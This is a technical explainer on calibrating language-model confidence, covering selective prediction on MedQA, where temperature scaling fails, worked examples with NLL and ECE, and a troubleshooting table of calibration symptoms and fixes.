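Ranking is what matters when a model answers only the questions it is likely to get right and leaves the others to a person. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, tested this on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They used three different rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions and state a confidence, then looked for a confidence threshold above which at least 75% of the answers were right.

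The model rewarded only for correct answers never reached that target. Its stated confidences ranged from 50% to 100%, but on the questions used to choose the threshold, even the answers given with 100% confidence were right only 66.6% of the time. Fitting a temperature gave $T \approx 47.9$, which narrowed the confidences to about 50% to 62%. The scaling did not change the order of the answers, so those with the highest confidence were still right 66.6% of the time.

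That temperature depends partly on the number the program substituted for a stated 100%. For 100% to become 62% at $T = 47.9$, the substitute must have been within about one part in ten billion of 100%. If the program had used 99%, a temperature of about 9.4 would have given the same 62%.

Training for better calibration did not produce the best ranking either. On questions like those used in training, the model with a Brier penalty in its reward had an ECE of 5%, against 24% for a model rewarded for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. But among the most confident 10% of answers, the ranking-trained model was right 66.0% of the time and the Brier-trained model 53.5%.

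On MedQA, both models reached the 75% target on the questions used to choose the threshold. On the test questions, accuracy stayed at 78.9% for the ranking-trained model but fell from 81.0% to 72.2% for the Brier-trained one. The samples are too small to support Luo, Wu and colleagues' view that the methods differ in how well they generalise. The Brier-trained model's percentages correspond to 17 correct answers out of 21, then 13 out of 18. The second result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 49% to 88%.

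### When no single temperature is enough

Chidambaram and Ge prove that temperature scaling can fail even when the temperature is fitted to the true probabilities. They consider overlapping classes, where the same kind of input can have either of two labels, and a classifier trained until it is nearly certain of every training label. In the overlap, each of the two labels should get 50%. The classifier instead gives almost all the probability to the label of a nearby training example, and its logit for the other valid label may be no higher than its logits for unrelated labels. No temperature can then raise the valid label's probability without also raising the probabilities of the unrelated ones.

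Suppose there are 100 classes, every input has two equally likely labels, and the classifier's top logit leads all 99 others by the same amount. The best temperature correctly gives the top label 50% but spreads the rest evenly, so the other likely label gets only 0.5%. The ECE is zero because it is computed from only the top answer. The NLL is 2.99, compared with 0.69 for the true probabilities and 4.61 for an even split.

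According to the theorem, the excess loss grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, as it does for random guessing. Chidambaram and Ge therefore call the scaled classifier "asymptotically no better than random", but this describes only the rate of growth. In the example, the classifier's excess loss is 2.30, compared with 3.91 for an even split. With four options, the classifier's excess loss would be only 0.55. The theorem also assumes near-certainty on every training example, which fits a model fine-tuned repeatedly on a small dataset better than one pretrained on a huge amount of text.

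Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. On the two-class data with the most overlap, the scaled classifier had an NLL of 4.30. Giving each class a probability of 0.5 would have produced an NLL of 0.69, and a working search could have come close to that by raising the temperature. The experiments followed Guo and colleagues' implementation, so the convergence fault that Berta and colleagues found may explain the high NLL.

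The limit that Berta and colleagues found on bell-shaped data applies even to yes-or-no questions. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are equally likely to be correct, and the model's log odds for "Yes" follow a bell curve in each case. When "Yes" is correct, the curve has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. When "No" is correct, it has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 3. Bayes' rule gives the true log odds for a model output of $z$:

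$$-\frac{(z-2)^2}{2} + \frac{(z+2)^2}{18} + \ln 3$$

The squared terms don't cancel because the two curves have different widths, so the right correction isn't a simple division by $T$.

| Model's log odds for "Yes" | Confidence at T = 1 | How often "Yes" is correct | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 75% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 1.01 |
| 3 | 95% | 88% | 1.51 |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 3.64 |

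In this example, the model's most confident answers are less reliable than its moderately confident ones. At log odds of 5, "Yes" is correct only 34% of the time, and no positive temperature can lower the probability the model assigns to it below 50%.

A single temperature often works nearly as well as a richer correction. Berta and colleagues compared temperature scaling with their regularised matrix method on five image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For four of them, temperature scaling achieved about 95% or more of the matrix method's reduction in NLL. For LeNet-5, a much older design, it achieved only 29%. They didn't test language models, so a developer with enough labels would have to run the same comparison to find out whether a richer correction is worthwhile.

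### Symptoms, causes and next steps

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Very large T, or T at the top of the search range | Confidence carries little information; the program replaced stated values of 100% with numbers extremely close to 100%; answer labels don't match the options | Plot the confidences, check the labels and the replacement value, then try another measure of confidence |
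| T near zero | The calibration set contains no errors or very few | Keep T = 1 and label more questions, including harder ones |
| NLL on the calibration set above its value at T = 1 or above ln K | The search failed | Compute the NLL on a grid of temperatures |
| Good overall ECE but bad subgroups | Different subjects or question types need different temperatures | Confirm on new questions, then fit a temperature per group or predict one |
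| Good ECE but a ranking score near 0.5 | Every answer has roughly the average accuracy as its confidence | Use another measure, such as agreement between prompts or samples |
| ECE falls but NLL rises | A few confident mistakes, wrong labels, or errors that cancel within bins | Read the questions with the highest loss and change the binning |
| Two-option confidence stuck near 50% while accuracy is far lower | The model prefers the wrong option, or the program reads the logits at the wrong point | Inspect the prompt and the token position; change the model if its answers are wrong |
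| One option letter gets too much probability | The model is biased towards that letter | Shuffle the options, or fit an offset for each letter |
| Good test results but bad calibration in use | The questions, prompt template or model have changed | Label a random sample from use, compare with T = 1, and refit |
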